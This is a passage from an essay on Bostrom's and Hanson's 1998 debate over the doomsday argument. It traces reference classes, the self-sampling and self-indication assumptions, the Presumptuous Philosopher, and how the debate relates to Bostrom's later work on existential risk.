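Bostrom accepted that change might be a serious alternative to doom, though bad news for anyone who hoped to live on personally as a posthuman. But he wanted a better way to choose the reference class than asking what seems fair. The best he had was a test based on the amnesia chamber. If you imagine forgetting your birthday, you would assign a probability of about 1/12 to having been born in March. But you cannot imagine forgetting everything except that you are a material object, because whatever was left would not be you and would not assign probabilities. So you cannot regard yourself as a random sample of all material objects.

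Hanson replied that "animal", "primate" and "conscious mind" would avoid this problem and seemed less biased. Bostrom doubted that you could forget whether you were a human or a flatworm and still be the same rational being. Hanson similarly found it hard to believe that anyone could make him forget so much that he couldn't tell he was not a Martian living on Hermes in 2200. Bostrom then conceded that the test gives only a lower bound on the class and gradually breaks down in cases like this one. This is a serious limitation because the main dispute was about posthumans, who are at least as unlike us as Hanson's Martian.

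### How far the forecast moves

Hanson also claimed that the shift is small. He relied on a paper by Jonathan Oliver and Kevin Korb of Monash University, which he took to show that, with a uniform prior, learning a low birth rank reduces the expected total number of humans by less than a factor of ten. Bostrom said Oliver and Korb had shown this only for a few special cases.

The calculation is short. Let every total $N$ up to some limit $U$ be equally probable at first, so that the expected total is about $U/2$. Once you know your rank $r$, the probability of each total from $r$ to $U$ is proportional to $1/N$. The average of $N$ is then

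$$E(N\mid r)\approx\frac{U-r}{\ln(U/r)}$$

When $U$ is much larger than $r$, the expected total therefore falls by a factor of about $\ln(U/r)/2$. This factor is 3.5 when $U$ is a thousand times $r$, and it grows without limit as $U$ increases. Hanson answered "You're right" but added that the logarithm grows very slowly. With a rank of 60 billion, for example, the factor reaches ten only when $U$ is about $3\times10^{19}$ people.

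But the expected total is a poor measure of the shift because the largest possible totals dominate it. If $U$ is a thousand times $r$ and you use your rank only to rule out totals smaller than $r$, the chance that the final total will be at most ten times your rank is 0.9%. After the doomsday shift, it rises to 33%. This change matters more than the factor of 3.5 to someone who wants to know whether humanity will end fairly early.

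Korb and Oliver also published a critique in *Mind*, and Bostrom replied in *The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking*. In one of their examples, the prior is uniform up to 2,048 billion people and your birth rank is 60 billion. Taking that rank into account lowers the expected total to 562 billion. Bostrom puts the starting figure at 994 billion and the reduction at over 43%, but the mean of that prior is about 1,024 billion, so the reduction is about 45%. He also rejects the uniform prior, because he thinks a total between 100 and 200 billion is obviously much more probable than one in an equally wide range just above $10^{20}$.

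Another of their objections applies the argument to a single life. They say that if you count the minutes since you first learned that the argument could apply to your own lifespan, you should expect to die before you finish their article. Bostrom replies that your prior probability of dying in the next half hour is far too low for that. The objection also assumes a particular reference class, the moments in which people are aware of the argument. Even with that class, the moments of other people's lives are outsiders, and we know roughly how long those lives last.

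### "I could have been a rock"

Hanson's more basic complaint was that defenders of the argument had never said exactly which possibilities they were assigning probabilities to. He posted a toy model to the list on 18 August (Hanson 1998, in *Doomsday Example*) and developed it in his essay *Critiquing the Doomsday Argument*, dated 27 August.

In the essay, Hanson describes four small universes. Each has 20 slots, one for each of four places at each of five moments, and each slot holds a rock, a monkey, a human or a posthuman. In one universe, humans never evolve. In another, which Hanson calls "doom soon", a single human appears and dies out at once, while the monkeys live on. In the remaining two, humans displace the monkeys, and then either everything dies or posthumans take over. You know that you are a human at the third moment, which rules out only the universe without humans. If the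 four universes were equally probable at first, the probability of "doom soon" is now one third.

A defender of the doomsday argument divides each universe's prior probability equally among the members of the reference class that it contains. The answer then depends heavily on the class:

| Who counts | Members if humans die out at once | Members if everything dies later | Members if posthumans take over | Probability of doom soon |
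|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1 | 3 | 3 | 60% |
| Humans and posthumans | 1 | 3 | 7 | 68% |
| Monkeys, humans and posthumans | 8 | 6 | 10 | 32% |
| Every slot | 20 | 20 | 20 | 33% |

Hanson gives 72% for humans and posthumans, but his formula, $1/(1+\tfrac13+\tfrac17)$, comes to 68%. Counting monkeys removes the doomsday effect, since the universe where humans die out at once still has plenty of monkeys. Hanson saw no satisfactory principle for choosing between these classes. He compared people who count only beings at least about as intelligent as themselves to people who define "educated" as having at least their own level of education.

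He preferred to count every slot, because the physics of a universe applies equally to atoms that form an observer and atoms that don't. The atoms that make up a human could have made a rock, and in that sense, he wrote, "I could have been a rock." Counting every slot restores the probability of one third.

Bostrom asked Hanson to imagine a world containing only an apple and a pear. If you and I could each have been any object, there must be one such world in which you are the apple and I am the pear, and another in which we are swapped. Bostrom could see no difference between these worlds unless people have metaphysical souls. Hanson thought the idea that he could have been any object was no more metaphysical than the idea that he could have been Bostrom. Bostrom replied that the second idea was only shorthand for what Hanson could forget about himself while remaining Hanson. This answer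 works well for ordinary facts such as a date of birth, but it helps less with distant posthumans, where Bostrom's own test fails.

Bostrom's second example is weaker. A random process creates a thousand small universes, each containing ten humans, and about 900 of them also contain a trillion trillion stones. About 90% of humans therefore live among stones. Bostrom argued that anyone who includes stones in the reference class must think they live in a universe without stones, since otherwise they would probably have been a stone. Hanson replied, in a passage Bostrom quotes, that about 9,000 of the 10,000 humans live among stones, so a person who includes stones and then learns that they are human still gets a 90% probability of living among stones. Bostrom objected to Hanson's prior, but Hanson's count is correct for a known collection of universes.

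### Amnesia and optimism

Bostrom told Hanson that he did not need the rocks to resist the argument, because SIA alone would cancel the shift. Hanson began his defence of SIA with a touring musician who wakes up hung over in a hotel room and can't remember who he is. Only a quarter of musicians have lasting careers, but those who do spend three times as many days in hotels on tour. They therefore account for half of all the days musicians spend in hotels, so he should put his chance of being one of them at 50%, not 25%. Similarly, Hanson argued, a person who has forgotten their place in history should become more optimistic about humanity. Learning that they live early then only returns them to the ordinary forecast.

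The musician's reasoning is sound, but a defender of the doomsday argument can accept it, because the other musicians really exist and are therefore outsiders. If humanity is alone, Hanson must also reason about people who may never exist, and the hotel example does not support doing so.

Bostrom replied that he had once thought this objection refuted the argument, until he noticed the problems of infinity and coincidence. Hanson accepted that we are most probably in an infinite universe if one is possible, but said he could make no sense of the coincidence problem. He insisted that the usual forecasts start from not knowing whether humanity will last long enough for you to be born. Bostrom answered that most people had never reasoned this way, since they were not certain that the universe is infinite. But people probably didn't make their forecasts from the amnesia chamber either, since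 they knew what year it was when they thought about wars and asteroids.

### The closing statements

On 30 August Hanson decided that it was time to stop. His summary, *Doomsday Closing Argument* (Hanson 1998), separated two arguments. The first is that most members of an exponentially growing population that suddenly ends live near the end, so a long future would make us unusual. He thought this might be a reason to look for weak points in an optimistic forecast, since people like to think they are special, but not a reason to change it much, since we are special in some ways and this could be one of them. He thought the second, the argument from amnesia, fails because it applies ordinary priors to a person who already has good reason for optimism. He accepted that such a person should become more pessimistic on learning that they live early, but saw no reason there to be pessimistic himself,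 since "I don't have amnesia."

Bostrom replied the next day. He no longer presented the argument as a threat to the core of transhumanism. As he understood it, the argument limits which views of the future and of the universe are tenable, without showing that doom is likely to come soon. An early doom would fit those limits, and he hoped that some of the alternatives would fit the transhumanist vision. He considered SIA consistent but implausible, though he did not rule out that it should be accepted. Including things that are not observers still seemed incoherent to him. If you were as likely to be a grain of sand as a person, he argued, it would be astonishing that you are a person, and it is unclear whether the bacteria in your body would count separately. He called the question of what to include, such as posthumans, "perhaps the biggest remaining philosophical problem in anthropic reasoning".

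Hanson replied again the same day. He wrote that counting rocks had never been central to his case. He had only been exploring whether a description of the world should include which person you turned out to be, and he would rather give up that idea if he could not find a satisfactory physical version of it.

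## From the preprint to Anthropic Bias and existential risk

Bostrom never published the preprint, but between 1998 and 2002 he reworked its ideas in several papers, a doctoral thesis and *Anthropic Bias*. In the book's chapter *The Doomsday Argument*, he writes that he thinks the argument "ultimately fails", although none of the usual objections refutes it. He had no diagnosis of the argument in 1997, and he reached this one by changing his mind about the reference class.

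### Random sampling becomes a principle

Bostrom's reply to Korb and Oliver in *Mind* stays close to the preprint. He outlines the amnesia chamber again, keeps the no-outsider requirement and still calls the reference class problem unsolved. He replaces the preprint's term "episodes" with "person-segments".

He also answers the objection that nobody is a random sample of humanity, because our genes tie us to a particular stage of evolution. He borrows an example from Leslie, in which experimenters rear three humans of one sex in one century and five thousand of the other sex in another. A woman who knows only this should be almost certain that the large group is female, even though her genes made her female either way. The example answers the objection well, but it gives little support to the doomsday argument, which compares hypotheses with different total populations. In the example, 5,003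 people exist whichever sex is in the majority.

Bostrom allowed that one kind of correlation would matter. Suppose that the reference class is everyone who thinks about the doomsday argument, and that only people living around the end of the twentieth century ever do so. Every member would then live in that period however long humanity lasted, so finding yourself in it would not be evidence for early extinction. His later solution generalises this point.

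In his thesis of June 2000, Bostrom made random sampling into a general principle, the self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class. In the acknowledgements, he thanks Leslie for "convincing me that I was wrong on a crucial point three years ago". He does not name the point, but the date fits the months when he gave up his critique and finished the preprint.

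SSA only specifies what probability you should give to being a certain kind of observer, if the world is a certain way. It is not a claim that a lottery placed you in history. In *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, Bostrom (2001) illustrates SSA with a dungeon of a hundred cells, ninety blue on the outside and ten red. A prisoner who cannot see the outside of his cell should be 90% sure that it is blue, and if all the prisoners bet accordingly, ninety of them win.

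His other argument for SSA comes from cosmology. In a large enough universe, random processes will occasionally produce a brain in any possible state, including one that seems to remember measuring the wrong value of a physical constant. Every theory of such a universe therefore predicts that somebody will make any given observation, so no observation could count against any of these theories. Cosmologists do test them, so they must be relying on a further assumption. SSA supplies it by making the probability of your observation equal to the fraction of observers who make it. This made the doomsday argument harder to dismiss, because anyone who rejected random sampling to avoid its conclusion now had to explain how else cosmologists could test their theories.

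Bostrom also found new uses for the no-outsider requirement. In *The Doomsday Argument* he uses it to criticise Gott's rule. If you might have visited the site of the Berlin Wall before the wall went up or after it came down, finding it standing is some evidence that it lasts a long time, and Gott leaves this out. In the 2001 paper, Bostrom thought the requirement probably ruled out the doomsday argument as well, since astronomical evidence suggested an infinite universe with infinitely many intelligent species. He is more cautious in the book, because outsiders cancel the shift only if you know how many of their civilisations are short-lived.

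### The serpent's advice

In the 2001 paper, Bostrom also considers what else follows from SSA if the reference class contains every observer. In one thought experiment, Adam and Eve are the only people in the world, and they know that they will have billions of descendants if Eve becomes pregnant and that there will never be anyone else if she doesn't. A serpent tells them that they needn't worry about pregnancy. It argues that if Eve becomes pregnant, the probability that they would be the first two of more than two billion people is below one in a billion, whereas if she doesn't, they are certain to be the first two. Even if the ordinary chance of pregnancy is one half, Bayes' theorem then puts the chance that Eve will become pregnant below one in a billion.

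This is the doomsday calculation in another setting, but here one can't object that nobody knows what prior to give to human extinction. Eve can have plenty of medical statistics from beings outside her reference class, and they make almost no difference to the answer. Leslie did not accept the result, because he thought this sort of reasoning works smoothly only if the future is already as good as settled. Bostrom considered that irrelevant, and added that we can in any case judge SSA by what it would imply for Eve in a deterministic world.

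In the book's *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, Bostrom defends SSA against the charge that it gives the couple magical powers. Someone outside the reference class who knew the same facts about the world would still put the risk at one half. SSA therefore implies only that Eve would be rational to expect to be safe, not that she would be safe. From the outside, she is as likely to be wrong as right. Any method of reasoning about probability misleads some people in unusual situations, and the first two humans are in a very unusual one.

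Bostrom still found the advice to Eve "deeply counterintuitive". He had a similar reaction to Quantum Joe, who is alone in the universe and builds a device that outputs a random digit. Unless the digit is zero, a machine will make ten thousand clones of him. Joe knows that the physical chance of a zero is 10%, but under SSA he should be 99.9% sure that the digit will be zero. Bostrom had no further argument against anyone willing to accept these results, but he thought they gave everyone else a reason to look for a better principle.

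### A choice that removes the shift

Bostrom noticed that the strange results arise only when the hypotheses imply different numbers of observers. In *Observation Selection Theory*, the book's tenth chapter, he returns to the preprint's idea of counting parts of lives, which he now calls observer-moments. Under the strong self-sampling assumption (SSSA), you should treat your present observer-moment as a random sample from all the observer-moments in its reference class. If a man with amnesia spends two hours in one room and one hour in another, he should always be two-thirds sure that he is in the first. The length of a moment does not matter, provided that all moments are equally long.

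The following case shows what this adds. A machine tosses a fair coin in an empty world. If it lands heads, the machine creates one person with a black beard and one with a white beard. If it lands tails, it creates only the black-bearded person. Everyone knows this. They spend an hour in the dark and then an hour with the lights on and a mirror. Counting one observer-moment per person per hour gives:

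| Observer-moments | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| In the dark | 2 | 1 |
| Knowing that the beard is black | 1 | 1 |
| Knowing that the beard is white | 1 | 0 |
| All | 4 | 2 |

The lights come on and you see that your beard is black. If all the observer-moments belong to one reference class, then the probability of being in the one where you know your beard is black is 1/4 on heads and 1/2 on tails, so the probability of heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3. This is the doomsday shift. The black-bearded person corresponds to people who live early, and the white-bearded person to those who live only if humanity lasts.

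We can now put the moments in the dark in one class, the moment when someone knows their beard is black in another, and the moment when someone knows their beard is white in a third. If you see that your beard is black, then everyone in your class sees a black beard, whichever way the coin landed. Your evidence has probability 1 on both outcomes, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2.

Bostrom's observation equation covers both ways of counting. For each possible observer-moment $\sigma$, let $P(w_\sigma)$ be the prior probability of the world it lives in, and let $n_\sigma$ be the number of observer-moments in that world that belong to its reference class. The probability of a hypothesis $h$ on your evidence $e$ is then

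$$P(h\mid e)=\frac{\sum_{\sigma\in h\cap e}P(w_\sigma)/n_\sigma}{\sum_{\sigma\in e}P(w_\sigma)/n_\sigma}$$

The lower sum runs over all possible observer-moments that have your evidence, and the upper sum over those for which $h$ is also true. With a single class, the black-bearded moment contributes $\tfrac12\div4=\tfrac18$ on heads and $\tfrac12\div2=\tfrac14$ on tails, which gives heads a probability of 1/3. With separate classes, it contributes $\tfrac12$ on each. The equation does not determine the reference class, so you have to supply it. Another version gives observer-moments different weights, which Bostrom suggests could let clearer or more intense ones count for more. The preprint had raised the question of whether they should, without answering it.

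### Is it legitimate to change classes?

The amnesia chamber argument is an obvious objection. While you were in the dark, you knew you would certainly have a black beard if the coin landed tails, but had only an even chance of one if it landed heads. You should therefore have planned to become two-thirds sure of tails if your beard turned out to be black, and there seems to be no reason not to follow that plan once you see that it is.

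Bostrom answers that you have done more than add a fact to what you knew. In the dark, you also knew that your present observer-moment had not yet seen its beard. That is no longer true, because "this observer-moment" now refers to a different one. If the two moments belong to different reference classes, the probabilities assigned at the earlier one need not constrain those assigned at the later one.

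This shows that you don't have to follow the plan, but dropping it can expose you to a guaranteed loss. In the dark, you would consider it fair to agree that if your beard is black, you will win \$10 on tails and lose \$20 on heads. Once you have seen a black beard and returned to even odds, you would also consider it fair to win \$15 on heads and lose \$15 on tails. Together, the bets lose you \$5 however the coin landed. The preprint had used a guaranteed loss of this kind to argue that the shift was unavoidable. Someone who adopts separate classes has to say that the two observer-moments are entitled to different odds, even though they belong to the same person and both bets affect that person's money.

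Bostrom recommends a reference class that depends on context because the universal class has consequences like the advice to Eve. He does not claim to have proved that the classes must differ, and he grants that someone who accepts those consequences may keep the universal class.

### The limits on a reference class

Bostrom shows that the simplest alternative, counting only observer-moments that you could not tell apart from your own, is too narrow. Suppose one theory says there are two people with black beards and one with a white beard, and an equally probable theory says there is one with a black beard and two with white beards. Everyone can see their own beard, and yours is black. This should make you two-thirds sure of the first theory, but if your reference class contains only black-bearded moments, both theories make your evidence certain and you learn nothing. In cosmology, we similarly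 could not reject a theory that gave the wrong temperature for the background radiation left over from the Big Bang, because in a large universe a few deluded observers would still measure the value that we measure.

So the reference class must include some observer-moments that differ from yours. In *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, Bostrom argues that cosmology needs a class only slightly broader than the narrowest one, while the doomsday argument needs a much broader class that includes people in the distant future, who may have different beliefs and concerns and perhaps minds that run on different hardware. This weakens the link that SSA had created between the doomsday argument and cosmology, because a person can reject the doomsday argument and still test theories of the universe.

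The argument can weaken by degrees as fewer later people count as members of your reference class. In the earlier example, the prior is 5% for a total of 200 billion humans and 95% for 200 trillion. Assuming everyone has the same number of observer-moments, the posterior for the smaller total is 98% if all later people are in your class. If only one in a hundred of those born after the first 200 billion is similar enough to count, it is 37%. If none of them is, it remains 5%. Bostrom therefore thinks the argument has more force against a future full of people very like us than against populous futures in general.

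Bostrom suspected that some freedom in choosing a class would always remain, and compared it to the freedom that reasonable people have in choosing their priors. In the preprint, he had found it hard to believe that reason could rule out oaks and self-centred classes and then leave the rest undetermined. In the book, he accepts almost exactly this and uses it to explain why the argument is "non-compelling". A scientific argument should work with any class that a reasonable person might choose, and the Doomsday argument doesn't. That is a good reason to say nobody has to accept its conclusion, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know how probable extinction is, since two reasonable people can still get 5% and 98% from the same facts.

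### The Presumptuous Philosopher

SIA offers a way to avoid the doomsday conclusion without such a careful choice of reference class. The physicist Ken Olum defended SIA in *The Doomsday Argument and the Number of Possible Observers* (2002). He accepted SSA and used SIA to cancel the doomsday shift. Unlike earlier supporters, he also tried to answer the main objection to SIA, Bostrom's story of the Presumptuous Philosopher.

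In the story, physicists have two remaining candidates for a theory of everything and consider them about equally plausible. One implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to do a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because by SIA the second theory is already a trillion times more probable. Bostrom explains that the doomsday shift cannot cancel this because the philosopher does not know his birth rank among all the observers in the universe.

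Olum agreed with the philosopher, provided that the two theories started out equally probable, but he questioned whether they should. Suppose a stranger promises to give you \$10 tomorrow if you give him \$1 today. If you refuse, you presumably think the chance that he will pay is below 10%. If he promises \$10 million and you still refuse, you must think it is below one in ten million. Unless you trust promises less as they grow, he can always get your \$1 by promising enough. Olum suggested that a theory should perhaps likewise start out less probable the larger the universe it describes.

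Bostrom and Ćirković, in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption* (2003), found this unconvincing. Scientists prefer theories with few independent assumptions, but they have no general preference for small universes, and most cosmologists are willing to believe in an enormous one. The proposed prior would also have to cancel SIA, which Olum had used to cancel the doomsday shift.

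They then changed the story so that the prior no longer helps. The two new theories agree about the size of the universe, but in one, observers are a trillion times as densely packed. The philosopher bets \$10,000 against \$1,000 on the denser universe and loses. The experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of being misleading, so he still gives the less dense universe a probability of only about one in a million, and he makes the same bet again.

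The revised story answers Olum's suggestion about size. The lost bet is weaker evidence against SIA than it seems, because the story stipulates an outcome that is almost impossible under SIA. The objection to SIA is that it seems absurd to be so confident before anyone has looked. But Quantum Joe is just as presumptuous about his random digit, and his confidence comes from SSA with a universal reference class. Bostrom can reject both only because he lets the reference class vary.

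Others tried to weaken the objection or do without both principles. Bradley Monton argued in 2003 that the doomsday argument applies even if you do not know your birth rank, in which case it could offset the philosopher's preference for the larger universe. Bostrom replies in his annotated web list, *The Doomsday Argument*, that everyone comes from some planet or region, so coming from ours is no reason to favour the smaller universe. Darren Bradley defended Bostrom in 2005.

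In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, the statistician Radford Neal (2006) proposed a different rule. You take as your evidence that somebody exists with exactly your memories and experiences, rather than imagining a random draw. Such a person is more likely to exist in a world with more people, so the rule usually has much the same effect as SIA and removes the doomsday shift. It has the advantage of needing no reference class. But in a universe so large that somebody with your exact memories is certain to exist, the evidence no longer favours any theory over another. The same problem led Bostrom to reject the narrowest reference class.

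### Did the argument lead Bostrom to existential risk?

In 2002, Bostrom published both *Anthropic Bias* and *Existential Risks*, a survey of dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. The doomsday argument may have led him to the subject of existential risk, and his writings document a connection between the two.

Leslie's version of the argument only adjusts a prior probability of extinction, which has to come from studying actual dangers. In the preprint, Bostrom mentions warfare, plagues, runaway global warming and high-energy physics experiments. By the time of the *Mind* paper, he was also considering a terrorist group with a doomsday virus, a nanotechnology disaster, and dangers that nobody had yet imagined. When he discusses priors in *Anthropic Bias*, he refers readers to his 2002 work on how humanity might become extinct. In *Predictions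 from Philosophy?*, written in 1997 and revised in 1998, he names the Doomsday Argument as one of his personal priorities and discusses it along with technological dangers and the Fermi paradox, which asks why we see no sign of extraterrestrial civilisations.

This shows that the argument gave him a reason to estimate the risks, though he might have taken them seriously without it. *Existential Risks* makes little use of the argument. Bostrom discusses it briefly among the indirect ways of estimating the danger, calls it highly controversial, and says that applying it to our actual situation would be a mistake. Most of the paper concerns particular threats, beginning with the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, and its case for taking them seriously does not depend on the doomsday argument.

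Bostrom had other sources for these concerns. The Extropians were already discussing nanotechnology when he joined their debate about doomsday, and *Anthropic Bias* cites the books of K. Eric Drexler, who had written about nanotechnology's potential as a weapon. Leslie's *The End of the World* is harder to separate from the argument, because it both defends the argument and surveys threats to humanity. Leslie also wanted people to act on these threats, for example by reducing nuclear arsenals and watching for meteors. A reader could support such efforts while rejecting the argument, which is roughly the position Bostrom reached.

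Hanson's Great Filter was another influence readily available to Bostrom, since Finney had mentioned it to the Extropians in 1996. The filter is an obstacle to spreading through space, and it may still lie ahead of us. Bostrom took up this idea in *Where Are They?* (2008), where he hopes that the search for extraterrestrial life finds nothing. If life were common, the filter would be more likely to come at a later stage, perhaps one we have not reached.

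The doomsday work's clearest influence on later work is its method of reasoning from the fact that we are here to make an observation. *Papers by Nick Bostrom* lists a 2010 paper he wrote with Ćirković and Anders Sandberg on what they call the "anthropic shadow". Some catastrophes would have prevented us from existing if they had happened in our recent geological or evolutionary past. We could therefore never find one there, however common they are, so estimating the danger by counting past disasters may put it too low. Unlike the doomsday argument, this reasoning does not require us to count anyone who might live in the future.
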